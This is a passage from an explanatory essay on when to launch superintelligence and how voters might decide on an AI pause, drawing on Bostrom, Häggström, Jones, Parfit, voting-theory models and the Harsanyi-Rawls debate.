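Bostrom tries several changes to that model, keeping the constant death rate in most of them. For Ivan's case, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life today, the best delay drops to zero. If extra years are also worth less the more of them a person gets, it rises to 1.1 years. These assumptions are as much matters of taste as of fact, and two people of the same age could reasonably disagree about any of them.

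The value of a pause may also depend on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists and before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who accepts this could oppose a pause in training new models today but support a longer pause later.

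Bostrom also lists ways a pause might backfire. If it comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. It might also never end. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, they would rather wait, and when the new date arrives, their young and healthy successors may want to wait again. An electorate replaces its members in this way, but in his basic model the risk keeps falling, so each new group has less reason to delay than the last.

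A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would change the calculation more than most of these adjustments. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live to see it. If Judith survived those five years, she and Hana would then have much less to disagree about.

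### Priority for the worse-off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. They have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live until the odds improve. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This view, which philosophers call prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch when applied to these groups.

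According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth is lower in poor countries, by more than 25 years in the most extreme comparison. The gap is smaller when one compares the average number of years people have left, but he says it doesn't close.

It is harder to decide whether Judith is badly off. She has few years left, but she has already had 80, which is more than many people get. Bostrom doesn't think the years she has lived should weaken her claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived for less time. He thinks the total length of a person's life is a better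 measure. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This measure therefore also favours speed there.

The "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. It treats a life as a cup that is full at about 70, so dying earlier is a serious loss but living much longer adds little. Judith's cup is already full, so she has little to gain or lose. Hana is 20 and needs another 50 years to fill hers. With a 20% risk, a launch today would take away ten of those years on average, minus any she gains if a successful launch prevents an ordinary early death. Bostrom agrees that on this view the best launch date would be significantly later.

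He rejects the view. He suspects that extra years seem worthless at 80 mainly because of the illness, pain and loneliness that often come with them, and a successful launch is supposed to cure most of that. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But the study was about months, so it can't show that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the eighty-first, and nearly all of Judith's enormous stake consists of years like the thousandth.

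Bostrom also considers people who care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, but the granddaughter might accept an earlier one for her grandmother's, so he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. Even if they do, they bring relatives' interests closer together. If Judith is Hana's grandmother and each cares about the other's years as much as her own, both want the launch date that gives the two of them the most years in total. That date is today if death rates are constant, and seven or eight months from now with the more realistic rates above.

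### Häggström and the forum critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only the living, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people take future generations seriously. Bostrom states this limit clearly, but Häggström calls the statement a deniability clause that would let Bostrom argue for haste and then tell critics he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for his choice of which analysis to publish first, especially if a catastrophe could come before Bostrom finishes one that includes future generations.

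Häggström's second objection is that the calculation measures well-being when it should respect what people want. If someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He regards it as paternalism to impose a large risk of death on people on the grounds that they would want the gamble if they had thought it through.

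He is also troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström finds excessive, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That would give people like Hana more of a say. But a majority's agreement wouldn't show that the launch was good for everyone, since that majority could consist mostly of people with little time left.

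Readers made similar complaints when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum. One of the first commenters pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they understand. The commenter added that the surgery comparison omits the patient's own wishes and has a planner make the decision.

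Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks philosophers can study that part separately. He said that people care about their parents as well as their children, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the other analysis, which he had set aside. He also said that someone can calculate the consequences of a planner's choice without claiming the right to make it.

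This is a fair defence of studying one moral view at a time, but it limits what the results show about voters. If Judith cares deeply about humanity surviving her, waiting could be correct for her by Miller's definition, even though it shortens her life expectancy. Bostrom's formula gives the best date for her own lifespan, and only she can decide how much weight to give her other concerns. He acknowledges in a footnote that people's actual preferences may differ from these narrow interests, for this reason among others.

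Another commenter thought that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim chances of immortality. The rule does imply this, since under it a person with 40 years left and 1,400 to gain should prefer any launch with more than about a 3% chance of success to never launching. A medieval king offered those odds for his whole kingdom should also have accepted, with no weight given to his subjects' descendants. A third commenter answered that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as a sign of this. That may be true of how people live, but people who have fewer children can still want humanity to continue.

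### How much extra wealth is worth

Bostrom's high thresholds come almost entirely from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers what happens if AI mainly makes people richer. In the Stanford economist's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and brings a chance δ of human extinction. Society should carry on as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

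Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is how good life is at that level, and u′(c) is how much an extra dollar improves it. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so it makes sense to carry on. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

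As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and v rises, until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk. How soon that happens depends on γ, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption does as much good when she is rich as when she is poor. If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make her life. The table gives Jones's results for a risk of 1% a year.

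| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption multiplied by | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

People who agree about growth and danger but disagree about what money is worth may therefore accept very different risks. Jones made up the risks of 1% and 2%, and he doesn't claim to know whether AI should stop. But he finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing in the most extreme case, where AI makes consumption infinite, because those values imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

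Jones also notes that rich and poor people will feel differently about the gamble. In his formula, if γ is 2, a person with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year for growth of 10%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. At a risk of 2%, the poorer person wants to continue and the other two want to stop. This supports Bostrom's claim that poor people have more reason to want speed, but both Jones and Bostrom assume that the poor would share in the gains. A call-centre worker whose wages fall while everyone else gets richer doesn't have this reason to want speed.

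In Jones's second model, society takes the risk once, at the start. If γ is 2, it should accept up to a 4.9% risk of extinction for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because extinction and ordinary death both take away life. Voters who expect AI to cure diseases might reasonably accept about six times as much risk as voters who expect it only to make them rich.

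Jones's second model offers a choice between using AI now and never using it. He acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After a correction in August 2025, the code showed that some pause was best for certain values.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk of catastrophe could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. His rule then gives the same score to two events. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everybody dies. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The two are equally bad for a person who thinks only of herself and doesn't know which group she would be in. Jones also treats such risks as equal, but he notes that many people feel they shouldn't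 be. The survivors of the second event could have children, and humanity might continue for a very long time, which couldn't happen if everybody died. Counting only the living leaves out this difference.

Bostrom had considered delay from the impersonal view in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". The title refers to the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread through space, but who never will if progress comes too late. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Even a very long delay can therefore be worth a small reduction in the risk.

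A rough calculation shows why. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it launched successfully now, and count any years spent waiting as worth nothing. Launching now with a 20% risk of failure gives an average of 800 million years. A delay that lowered the risk to 19% would be worthwhile if it were shorter than about 12 million years.

If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, as Hana, Ivan and Judith accepted, the best delay for the billion-year future is about 160 years, by which time all three would be dead. If the future is only a million years long, the best delay is still about 95 years. The disagreement between Hana and Judith looks small compared with the one between the living and the unborn.

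However, the best delay falls to about 29 years if there is also a 0.1% chance each year that something else wipes out humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger. So the impersonal view does not always favour slowing AI. Jones also counts future people, and in one of his examples with infinite consumption, giving them more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because AI also halves the death rate in that example, so future people live longer and there are more of them. The exact figure depends heavily on a discount rate that Jones chose for illustration, and his model still assumes that refusing AI now means never having it. If future people could have the longer lives anyway, a century or so later, they would have little reason to want their ancestors to take the risk.

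The essay became very influential. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the intellectual foundation of the view that AI's threat to humanity's existence calls for special treatment, a view the post rejects. Häggström has criticised Bostrom's arguments on both sides of the question. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally, and he now has the same worry about the 2026 paper. Each conclusion comes from applying one standard consistently, and each would justify things that most people would find monstrous. Which standard to use is a separate moral question.

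### Why the unborn have no vote

Future people can't vote on slowing AI, tell anyone what they want, or bargain for it. Children can't vote either, though they have more years ahead of them than voters do, and so more reason to wait for a safer launch. A vote on the launch date would therefore tend to favour earlier dates than the population as a whole would.

Living voters could try to act for both groups. This is possible in principle for children, because a parent can ask which choice would be better for their child. For someone born long after the decision, that question often has no useful answer. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem.

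Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A long pause in AI would change which jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children. At first it would change only a few births, but those children would have children of their own, and after several generations there might be hardly anyone alive who would also have been born without the pause.

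Suppose a boy called Kofi is born in 2090 if the pause goes ahead. If it doesn't, his parents never meet, and another couple has a girl called Lena instead. The pause leaves Kofi poorer than Lena would have been, but his life is still good. He can't complain that the pause made him worse off, because without it he wouldn't exist. Lena likewise can't complain about the danger that people accepted before she was born. Parfit thought a choice like this can be wrong even when it is worse for nobody. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view has to deny this or find another reason to object to the choice.

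This also makes it impossible to find a majority interest that includes future people. If Kofi and Lena are glad to exist, Kofi would choose the pause and Lena would choose to carry on, whatever either option does to wages, medicine or safety. Extending the vote to a neighbouring region can also change the majority interest, but the people there already exist, whereas the decision about a pause determines which future people will exist. If the country pauses, nearly all of its distant descendants will have reason to be glad that it did. If it carries on, either it will survive and a different set of descendants will have reason to be glad of that, or it won't survive and there will be no descendants to object.

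## Voting without knowing who will gain

People alive to vote on a pause in AI may still not know whether it would help them. A bookkeeper may expect AI to replace some bookkeepers and raise the pay of others, without knowing which will happen to her. In Miller's theorem, such ignorance does little harm as long as both sides make mistakes at similar rates. But people who share this ignorance tend to vote the same way, and they can defeat a policy that would have helped most voters.

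### A policy that helps 60% and gets 40% of the vote

Suppose 40% of voters know that a policy would gain them 1 unit each. The other 60% know only that a third of them would gain 1 and the rest would lose 1. Each of these voters can expect

(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × (−1) = −1/3,

so they all vote against the policy, and it loses by 60 to 40. Yet 60% of voters would have gained from it, because a third of the uninformed group is another 20% of the electorate.

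Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) use an example like this in *Resistance to Reform* to explain why governments so often fail to adopt policies that economists recommend. None of the voters are irrational or afraid of risk, and they all know that most people would gain. Eighty percent of them vote for the option that is better for them. The other 20% would gain from the policy but don't know it, so they vote against it. Nobody who would lose votes for the policy by mistake, so the errors don't cancel out.

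The policy would pass unanimously if each winner gained more than 2 units and each loser still lost 1, because the uninformed would then expect to gain. It would also pass if people had votes in proportion to what they expected to gain or lose, since 40 people with one vote each would outvote 60 people with a third of a vote each.

Fernandez and Rodrik wrote about trade, though they thought the same logic applied to any reform whose winners are partly unknown. Applying it to AI is an inference. The table gives two examples, with invented groups. In one, a country with no limits on AI votes on a twelve-month pause. In the other, a safety review already delays every new model by twelve months, and the country votes on ending the review.

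| | Vote on a pause | Vote on ending the review |
|---|---|---|
| Know they would gain (40%) | People whose jobs AI is about to take | Investors, and patients waiting for a drug |
| Would gain but don't know it (20%) | People whose jobs turn out to be next | People whose pay AI turns out to raise |
| Would lose but don't know it (40%) | People whose pay AI would have raised | People whose jobs AI turns out to take |
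| Result | Pause fails, 60 to 40 | Review stays, 60 to 40 |

The same uncertainty keeps AI fast in one country and slow in the other. It favours the status quo, whichever that is.

Uncertainty can also get a bad policy adopted. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10% of voters know that they will gain 0.3. Another 20% will also gain 0.3 and the remaining 70% will lose 0.067, but these voters don't know which group they are in. Each of them can expect to gain about 0.015 on average, so everyone votes for a policy that harms 70% of the electorate. Once voters have lived with the policy, they can repeal it. If they reject a good policy, they never find out who would have gained, so they have no new reason to change their votes. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that mistaken rejections last longer than mistaken approvals.

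With AI, a mistaken pause might outlast a mistaken rejection of one. If voters reject a pause, AI keeps spreading, and the bookkeepers who lose their jobs to it learn that they would have gained from a pause and may vote for one next time. If voters approve a pause, fewer people find out what AI would have done for them. Fernandez and Rodrik reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that people learn nothing new under the status quo, which is more plausible for an old tariff than for a technology that changes every month. Still, a second vote would come too late for someone who had already lost her career, and a catastrophe might prevent one from being held.

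In their full model, workers can't predict how they will fare because each has to pay for training before she discovers how well the new trade suits her. If she expects voters to reverse the reform soon, she is less likely to recoup the cost of training, and she may vote against a reform she would have supported if it were permanent. Emil, the translator who used the year's delay to retrain, would similarly gain less from a pause that the next government was likely to cancel.

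Fernandez and Rodrik give suggestive historical examples. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which then became the strongest defender of the new policies. But a published comment under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), offers another explanation for this change. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and once they have moved, they vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start with full knowledge. A reform's later popularity is therefore weak evidence that it was in the majority interest when it began. For example, a translator who has spent four years becoming an AI engineer won't want AI slowed, even if slowing it would have been better for her before she retrained.

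### Voting as if everyone else were tied

Fernandez and Rodrik's voters ask only what they can expect to gain. Many game theorists assume that rational voters also ask what would probably be true if the other votes were tied, because a single vote changes the result only in that case.

Suppose everyone wants the same thing but only some people know which option achieves it. If an uninformed voter breaks a tie, she is likely to cancel out the vote of somebody better informed, so she does better to abstain, even if voting takes no effort. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described this problem, the swing voter's curse, in 1996. Kim and Fey (2005) explain in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* that the curse does no harm when these voters' interests match. Informed voters decide the outcome, and a large electorate almost certainly makes the choice it would have made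 with full information.

Experiments give this theory some support. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) found that people voted as if they knew about the curse, though they didn't adjust for it completely. But ties almost never happen in national referendums, and most voters have probably never considered what one would imply. The failure this theory predicts depends on voters reasoning about ties, so it is a less certain prediction about a vote on AI than Fernandez and Rodrik's, which doesn't depend on that reasoning.

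Bhattacharya (2013), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, asks when voters who reason in this way still reach the result that full information would have given. A large election does so under any voting rule if, for every change in what people believe about the facts, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch towards one particular option than away from it. If this condition fails, many voting rules have a Nash equilibrium that very probably gives a different result from the fully informed one.

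The condition doesn't require people to agree. News that frontier AI is more dangerous than they thought should move Hana, Ivan and Judith all towards a later launch, although Judith, who has the fewest years left, needs much worse news to change her vote. News about jobs may move people in opposite directions. An earlier draft, Bhattacharya (2007), gives the example of a country that votes on free trade without knowing whether its factories or its farms would prosper. News suggesting that the factories would prosper moves factory workers towards free trade and farmers away from it.

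By inference, the same could happen if a pause protected whichever jobs AI would take next and made everyone else wait for cheaper services. News that office work was next would make office workers more likely to support the pause and manual workers less likely to. Even news of danger could divide voters if some feared that a rival country would build the dangerous system first.

*Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2021) shows how such a vote goes wrong. Suppose that 55% of voters do office work, 45% do manual work, and office work is next. If voters knew this, the pause would pass 55 to 45. But suppose everyone believes that a tie would mean manual work was next. Office workers then vote against the pause and nearly all manual workers vote for it, so it gets about 45% and loses.

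This belief sustains itself because a few manual workers still vote according to the evidence they have seen, and they support the pause slightly more often when manual work really is next. The count is then slightly closer to a tie, as everyone believed. Bhattacharya finds three equilibria in elections of this kind. One gives the informed result, and in the other two the status quo can win even when the majority would be better off with the change.

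As evidence of a bias towards the status quo, Bhattacharya notes that only 8 of 44 proposed amendments to the Australian constitution have passed, and that about 41% of statewide ballot initiatives in the United States passed between 1904 and 2019. These figures fit the theory, but they would also fit if many of the proposals were bad and voters recognised this.

### Who needs to be informed

Voters can also adopt a pause that most people would be better off without. The next table uses numbers from one of Kim and Fey's examples, in which two groups have opposite interests whatever the facts are. The occupations are invented. Office work is again next, but only one voter in ten knows it.

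| Group | Share of voters | Better option for them | How the uninformed among them vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 35% | Pause | 95% abstain, 5% for carrying on |
| Manual workers | 34% | Carrying on | For the pause |
| People who gain from AI in any case | 30% | Carrying on | For carrying on |
| People who lose from AI in any case | 1% | Pause | For the pause |

Carrying on is better for 64% of voters, but 35.1% of the electorate votes for the pause and 35.0% against it, while the rest abstain. In a large enough electorate, even that small a margin is almost sure to hold. Uninformed manual workers vote for the pause because they think a tie would make it more likely that their own work was next. Most uninformed office workers abstain because slightly more of the informed voters are office workers than manual workers, so they are content to let the informed voters decide.

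Kim and Fey find that the disappointed majority can be as large as two thirds. The same electorate also has an equilibrium with the right result. By their formula, the equilibrium with the wrong result disappears once more than about 15% of these voters know the facts. A modest improvement in public knowledge could therefore prevent the wrong result, at least among voters who reason as carefully as these do.

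*Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese, 2020) models an election in which voters choose how much to learn, and those with more at stake choose to learn more. If learning takes no effort, the majority usually gets what is best for it. If it takes too much, nobody learns anything and the result doesn't depend on the facts. When the effort is moderate, a minority with a lot at stake can win, and the result can be the one with the greatest total welfare. This supports the idea that unequal information sometimes makes up for equal votes, which ignore how much each voter has at stake. But it requires that people can learn what they need to know, and a bookkeeper with her whole career at stake could read about AI every evening and still not know whether her job would be automated next.

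### When knowing the danger would settle the matter

Workers in different jobs may have opposite interests in a pause, however much they know about AI. On safety, people's interests may conflict only if the danger is moderate. Everyone may be better off continuing if AI is nearly harmless, and pausing if it is extremely dangerous. Odora (2024) studies votes with this structure, though not votes about AI, in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

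Let θ be how dangerous AI is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely before any evidence. Suppose a translator gains from a pause if θ is above 0.3, and a shareholder gains only if it is above 0.7. Their interests align when θ is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and conflict in between. Each voter sees one piece of evidence, which is alarming with probability θ and reassuring otherwise.

Before seeing any evidence, a voter's best estimate of θ is 1/2. Alarming evidence raises it to 2/3 and reassuring evidence lowers it to 1/3. An alarmed shareholder's estimate is still below her threshold of 0.7, so she votes against the pause. A reassured translator's estimate is still above his threshold of 0.3, so he votes for it. Everyone therefore votes by type, whatever evidence they see. If θ is 0.95, the pause would benefit every voter, and about 95% of them have seen alarming evidence. But if each voter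 is equally likely to be a translator or a shareholder, the pause has only a 50% chance of passing.

Odora proves that this happens whenever the chance of conflict is at least one third, and in the example it is 40%. It happens even if voters don't think about ties. Since everybody votes by type, they would learn nothing about the danger from a tie, and someone who had never heard of the swing voter's curse would vote the same way.

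Odora says that these voters meet Bhattacharya's condition, because alarming evidence makes a pause more attractive to both types, and concludes that the condition isn't enough. It seems doubtful that they meet it. The condition requires some voters to be likely to switch whenever beliefs change, and here nobody switches when the estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A real electorate would include people with thresholds between the translator's and the shareholder's, and some of them would switch, so the evidence would begin to affect the count.

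Real voters also see more than one piece of evidence and can discuss it before they vote, but discussion may not solve the problem. In a 2023 paper that adds discussion to the same model, Odora found that voters with partly conflicting interests generally can't all be expected to report their evidence truthfully. A shareholder who had seen something alarming might keep quiet for fear that θ was 0.6 and her warning would persuade others to vote for a pause that would harm her.

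### Three voters who reject a policy they like

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, uninformed voters expect to lose from the policy they reject. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that voters may reject a policy even when each uninformed voter expects to gain from it.

Mara, Nils and Olga are voting on a pause. Two of them would gain 2 units each and the third would lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. If they reject the pause, everyone gets 0. Before learning who would lose, each expects to gain (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 3 = 1/3 of a unit from the pause. They pass it unanimously if all three are known to be uninformed, and by two votes to one if all three know who would lose.

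Suppose each person has a 10% chance of privately learning their own payoff, and nobody can tell what the others have learned. People who have learned their payoff vote accordingly. Suppose also that uninformed people vote against the pause. Does this make sense for Mara if she is uninformed? Her vote matters only when Nils and Olga split. If Nils votes for the pause and Olga votes against it, Nils must have learned that he gains, so the loser must be Mara or Olga.

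| Loser | What must have happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Nils learned that he gains, and Olga learned nothing | 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.030 |
| Olga | Nils learned that he gains; Olga votes against either way | 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033 |

Mara's chance of being a winner is therefore 0.0333/0.0633, or about 53%, instead of the two thirds she started with. She would need 60% to break even, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. At 53% she expects to lose about 0.37 from the pause, so she votes against it. The same reasoning applies if Olga votes for it, and to the other two voters when they are uninformed. In general, if each voter learns their payoff with probability λ, Mara's chance of being a winner is 1/(2 − λ), and voting against is strictly better for her whenever λ is below one third.

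In this equilibrium, the pause passes only if both winners have learned that they gain, which happens 1% of the time. In 73% of cases, nobody has learned anything, and all three vote against the pause even though they privately think it is a good bet.

In a second equilibrium, uninformed people vote for the pause. If Nils and Olga split, whoever votes against it must have learned that they would lose. Mara is then certain to be a winner, so she votes for the pause, and it always passes. The three voters have the same interests and information in both equilibria. Only their expectation of how uninformed people will vote differs, and nothing in the example determines which expectation they will have.

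If Mara ignored ties and relied on her own expectation of 1/3, she would vote for the pause. So the failure depends on a calculation that few real voters make. But voters may reach a similar conclusion more directly, by wondering why better-informed people want the policy so much. Ali and colleagues see this kind of suspicion in the Brexit campaign, where the Leave side presented the elite's resistance to leaving the European Union as evidence that ordinary people would benefit from leaving. This suggests that voters could turn against slowing AI because AI companies support it, and against faster AI because investors are enthusiastic about it.

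### Good news for someone else

Whether Mara should be suspicious depends on what another person's good news implies about her own chances of gaining. If Nils learns that he gains, the policy may be good for most people, which would raise her chances. But he may also have taken one of a limited number of winning places, which would lower them. Ali and colleagues call a choice adversely correlated when the second effect can be strong enough to make an uninformed voter prefer the other option.

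More exactly, suppose that k other voters have received good news, nobody has received bad news, and an uninformed voter takes this into account. The choice is adversely correlated if she would then expect to lose from the policy for some value of k between 1 and (n − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of voters. Ali and colleagues prove that when few people are informed, an adversely correlated choice has an equilibrium in which the worse policy almost certainly wins. If the choice isn't adversely correlated, the better policy almost certainly wins in every equilibrium. ("Better" here means the policy that voters would prefer if none of them had learned anything.)

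In the example, the number of winners is fixed at two. If Nils is one of them, Mara and Olga have an equal chance of being the other, and Mara expects to lose half a unit. If there is also a chance that the pause gives all three of them 2 units, learning that Nils gains makes it more likely that everyone does. With these payoffs, adverse correlation disappears once the initial chance that everyone gains exceeds one in seven.

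If this carries over to AI, voters will be least suspicious of a pause when they see a good chance that it protects everyone, for instance from a catastrophe, and most suspicious when they see it mainly as a way to save a limited number of jobs. Ali and colleagues also find that adverse correlation is more likely when losses are large compared with gains, so a policy that ruined a few people and helped many a little would be especially vulnerable to it.

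The kind of news matters as well. If voters can learn only about totals, for example from a forecast that a pause would save two million jobs, the choice can't be adversely correlated, because news that makes Nils optimistic is good for Mara too. News about who will gain first has the opposite effect, because Mara learns only that someone else is ahead of her. For example, a rumour that the government has promised one profession protection from automation could make everyone outside that profession vote against the pause.

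News about who gains does harm here because it reaches only a few people. If Mara, Nils and Olga all learned their payoffs, the pause would pass by two votes to one. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, everyone already knew that 60% would gain, so repeating the total would have changed nothing. The policy could pass only if more than half of its hidden winners learned that they would gain. Publishing totals can therefore help when uninformed voters expect to gain but distrust each other's support. When they expect to lose, they need to know how the policy would affect them personally, which is much harder to forecast for AI.

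Voters may also distrust a policy for reasons unrelated to what others might have learned. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2026) describes a mindset in which people believe that one group's gains come at another's expense. In a survey of 20,400 US residents, people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to support redistribution and restrictions on immigration. Ali and colleagues show that rational voters can behave as if they had this mindset, but they don't show that real voters do so for the same reasons. If many people apply this mindset to every policy, even a convincing forecast that a pause would help most of them might not win their votes.

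## Whether an impartial standard gives one answer

A policy can be correct even if some people have good reason to dislike it. Most people think this about a fair tax, including many who would be better off without it. The same may be true of slowing AI. If the correct option is the one that is best when everyone's interests count impartially, it is correct both for people who gain from it and for people who lose, so there is a single correct answer, as the jury theorem requires.

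This reply depends on a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and each has some claim to be impartial. But they can give opposite answers about a policy even when everyone agrees on its effects.

### One pause under several standards

Suppose 100 people are deciding on a twelve-month pause in AI, and everyone knows what it would do.

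| Group | Number | Effect of the pause on each |
|---|---|---|
| People who get more time to adapt to AI at work | 60 | +1 |
| People whose pay AI would have raised | 30 | −3 |
| The worst-off, who keep badly paid jobs for longer | 10 | +2 |

The units measure how well people's lives go. Parfit notes in *Equality or Priority?* that a unit has to be an equal benefit whoever receives it, because otherwise we couldn't ask whether it matters more when it goes to someone worse off. So the units can't be dollars, because a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose also that the ten are the worst-off whether or not the pause happens.

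| Standard | For slowing | For continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority interest | 70 people gain | 30 people lose | Slowing |
| Total welfare | Gains of 80 | Losses of 90 | Continuing |
| Priority to the worst-off | The ten gain 2 each | Nothing | Slowing |
| Strongest complaint | 2, from each of the ten | 3, from each of the thirty | Continuing |

The majority interest does not reflect how much each person has at stake. The other three standards account for the size of gains and losses, but they still give different answers.

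### Total welfare and the equal chance

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) explains why an impartial person should care about the total. He imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he knows that he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official at best under socialism. This preference is only personal. It would be a moral judgement if the man chose as though he had the same chance of being each person in the society, from the best-off to the worst-off.

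Someone who chooses in this way, and wants the best result she can expect, picks the option with the highest average welfare. If the population is fixed, this is also the option with the highest total. In the example, she can expect

0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.1

from the pause, so she chooses to continue. The calculation resembles that of Fernandez and Rodrik's uninformed voters, but those voters really didn't know how they would fare. Harsanyi's chooser may know perfectly well that she is one of the sixty, and has to set that knowledge aside.

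Adding up welfare also requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory Harsanyi was criticising, doubted that such comparisons were sound enough to define justice. Harsanyi replied that people make them all the time, for instance when deciding which friend most needs their help. In his account, they do this by imagining themselves with the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, a student canteen that serves a lot of fish should be judged by whether the students like fish. He assumed that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so a person who knew those laws and everyone's history could compare without error.

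Nobody knows that much, and Harsanyi accepts that real comparisons are often wrong. A small mistake would matter in the example, because gains and losses would be equal if the winners' gains were an eighth larger than the table shows.

### Priority to the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, but he doesn't let them assume an equal chance of being in each place. They instead follow the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome. This leads to his difference principle, which judges a society's institutions by how well off they leave the worst-off. The pause raises the worst-off position by 2, so it ranks first under this principle.

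The principle compares positions regardless of who occupies them. If the pause had left the thirty poorer than the ten are without it, the thirty would be the worst-off group and the principle would favour continuing. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to one pause goes further than he did.

Harsanyi objects that this priority is absolute. If the pause gave the ten a hundredth of a unit each and took 3 units from each of the other ninety, the difference principle would still favour it. His own example is a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under the principle, the doctor must give the dose to the cancer patient because he is worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good.

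Rawls accepted results of this kind. He thought that refusing to help the worse-off person because someone else would benefit more treats the worse-off person merely as a means, which Kant had forbidden. Harsanyi found this argument forced, because the doctor who treats the healthier patient isn't using the cancer patient for anything, and if she were, giving the dose to the cancer patient would use the healthier patient even more.

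They also disagree about probability. Rawls rejected probabilities that rest on no evidence, such as an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi answered that people can't avoid them. If someone can choose between winning $100 if a candidate is elected and winning $100 if he isn't, her choice shows whether she thinks his chance is at least one half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off. In the example, she could be much less pessimistic and still favor the pause. She expects to gain from it if she thinks her chance of being one of the ten is above one in seven, instead of one in ten, and divides the remaining probability two to one between the other groups as before.

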